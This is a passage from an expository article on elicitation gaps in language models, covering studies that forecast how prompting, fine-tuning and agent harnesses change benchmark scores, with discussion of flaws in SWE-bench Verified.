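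A negative gap, like that of the largest Gemma 4 model, also shows that direct accuracy isn't an upper limit on what a model can express. Post-training lowered that model's direct accuracy from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its prompted accuracy was 82.3%. Chen and Jumelet scored the sentences inside each post-trained model's chat format, where a bare sentence may be unusual.

#### How much the correlations explain

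Chen and Jumelet also ranked the languages by the size of their gaps and measured how well the rankings agreed. The gaps of base models and their post-trained versions had a rank correlation of 0.603. Between different model families, the average correlation was 0.412.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. The base model's gaps therefore account for about 36% of the variation in the post-trained gaps, and another family's gaps account for about 17%. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, guessing which of two randomly chosen languages has the larger gap would be right about 71% of the time using the base model's gaps, and about 64% of the time using another family's.

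Chen and Jumelet take the correlation of 0.603 as a sign that the difficulty arises before post-training. The correlation may partly have a simpler cause: a model that knows little of a language's grammar can't have a large gap in that language before or after post-training. Ruling this out would require showing that the base model's gap predicts the later gap better than direct accuracy alone does.

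They had more success predicting which sentence pairs a model would get wrong after post-training. Some pairs that a base model gets right have a narrow *margin*, meaning that the correct sentence is only slightly more probable. When they compared a pair that the post-trained model got wrong with one that it still got right, the pair it got wrong had the narrower base-model margin between 68% and 82% of the time, depending on the family. But this predicts losses in direct accuracy, which change the gap only if prompted accuracy doesn't fall with them. How much direct accuracy each language lost also varied by family, and the average correlation between families was only 0.206.

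### Forecasting the gain from a prompt

These correlations describe models that the researchers had already tested. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used weaker models to forecast how much prompting methods would help stronger ones. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and condensed them into three numbers per model, which captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve for each task and prompting method. In simplified form,

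accuracy = σ(β · S + α),

where S is the model's three numbers, β and α are fitted values, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the predicted gap is the vertical distance between two fitted curves, one for accuracy with ordinary solved examples and one for accuracy with examples that show the reasoning. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with general capability x has accuracy σ(x − 3) without reasoning and σ(2x − 3) with it, where σ is the logistic function. The gap is zero at x = 0, 46 points at x = 2 and 12 points at x = 5. A prompting method can therefore seem useless for weak models, very helpful for middling ones and slightly helpful for strong ones, even though both curves are smooth.

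Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then tested them on 30 stronger models. They report that the curves gave accurate predictions both with and without reasoning, and that predictions from model size or training compute were less reliable. They also predicted the effect of *self-consistency*, which takes the most common answer from several reasoned attempts. Its benefit grew less with capability than the benefit of reasoning did.

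The fit excluded the stronger models, so this counts as a forecast, although those models already existed. For other tasks, Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newly released models. The predictions held up on tasks such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers.

A gap is harder to forecast than a score, because the errors in two predictions combine. If each prediction is typically off by 5 points and the errors are independent, the predicted gap will typically be off by about 7. The forecast also depends on the default condition staying the same. The GSM8K curves came from base models, so they could not reflect the later training that made reasoning the default.

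### Using fine-tuning as an early sign

A curve is of little use when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a signal in models that could not yet do a task when prompted. They found that, after fine-tuning, an ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more training examples shift this point further. They modelled the pattern as

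accuracy = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Here L is the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is roughly the accuracy of guessing, and A, k, α and C are fitted values. A model does better than guessing once its loss falls below E(D). To predict when prompting alone will work, the researchers reduce D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

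They tried this on four benchmarks with saved versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The predicted turning points were within 0.1 units of loss of the true ones. In some cases, the models used for the prediction had a quarter of the training compute needed for the ability to appear. The researchers chose benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded so they could check their predictions, but this means they were predicting events that had already happened.

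The method uses an elicitation gap as evidence about what future models will do by default. When a model can do a task after fine-tuning but not when prompted, a somewhat better model may soon do it when prompted. The forecast doesn't depend on whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or taught it, as long as the shift follows a regular trend. It predicts when prompting will start to work, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be in a new model.

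### Agents with low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made separate forecasts for agents in a simple harness and for the best agents anyone had built. In the *low-elicitation* condition, every model got the same basic tools for running commands and editing files. The *high-elicitation* forecast also used the best scores on public leaderboards, where developers had often tailored the harness to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62% with the best public one.

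To make the forecasts, the researchers first use a model's release date to predict its *Elo rating*, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They then use that rating to predict the model's benchmark score. The table shows their forecasts for January 2026, in percent, with the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
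| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 54 | 87 | 33 |
| Cybench, computer security exercises | 55 | 66 | 11 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agents were forecast to reach 90% around March 2026, and agents in the simple harness in January 2028. Better elicitation would therefore be equivalent to almost two years of model progress. On Cybench, the gap was only six months.

When Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on older models, its typical error was 9.5 points. That test used question-answering benchmarks, and some of the forecasts were for only two months ahead. If the forecasts for two conditions had independent errors of this size, the predicted difference between them would typically be off by 13 points, more than the predicted gap on Cybench.

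The researchers suggest that the Cybench gap is smaller because people had put far less work into raising scores on it. If so, predicting a gap partly means predicting how much work people will put into the benchmark, and the gap could grow just because the benchmark became popular. Release dates and Elo ratings contain no information about how much work people will do.

Actual scores from 2026 are a poor test of the SWE-bench forecast because the benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates it as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all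 of them and solved everything else would score no more than 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Seeing the problems in training would raise scores, so neither a score near 87% nor a lower one would show whether the forecast was right.

Pimpale and colleagues anticipated another problem with their low-elicitation forecast. They fitted it mostly to models that had not learned to reason at length, and warned that models that had might improve faster than predicted. With a newer model that reasons by default, the simple harness includes some of what used to be part of the high-elicitation condition.

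*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences between programming harnesses that were far smaller than the 33-point gap in the forecast, but it did not repeat Pimpale and colleagues' comparison of one basic harness with the best available. GPT-6 Astra's gap on ARC-AGI-3 was larger than 33 points. Someone who knew what the standard harness discarded could have expected a large gap before running the test, but the model's release date and Elo rating would not have indicated one.
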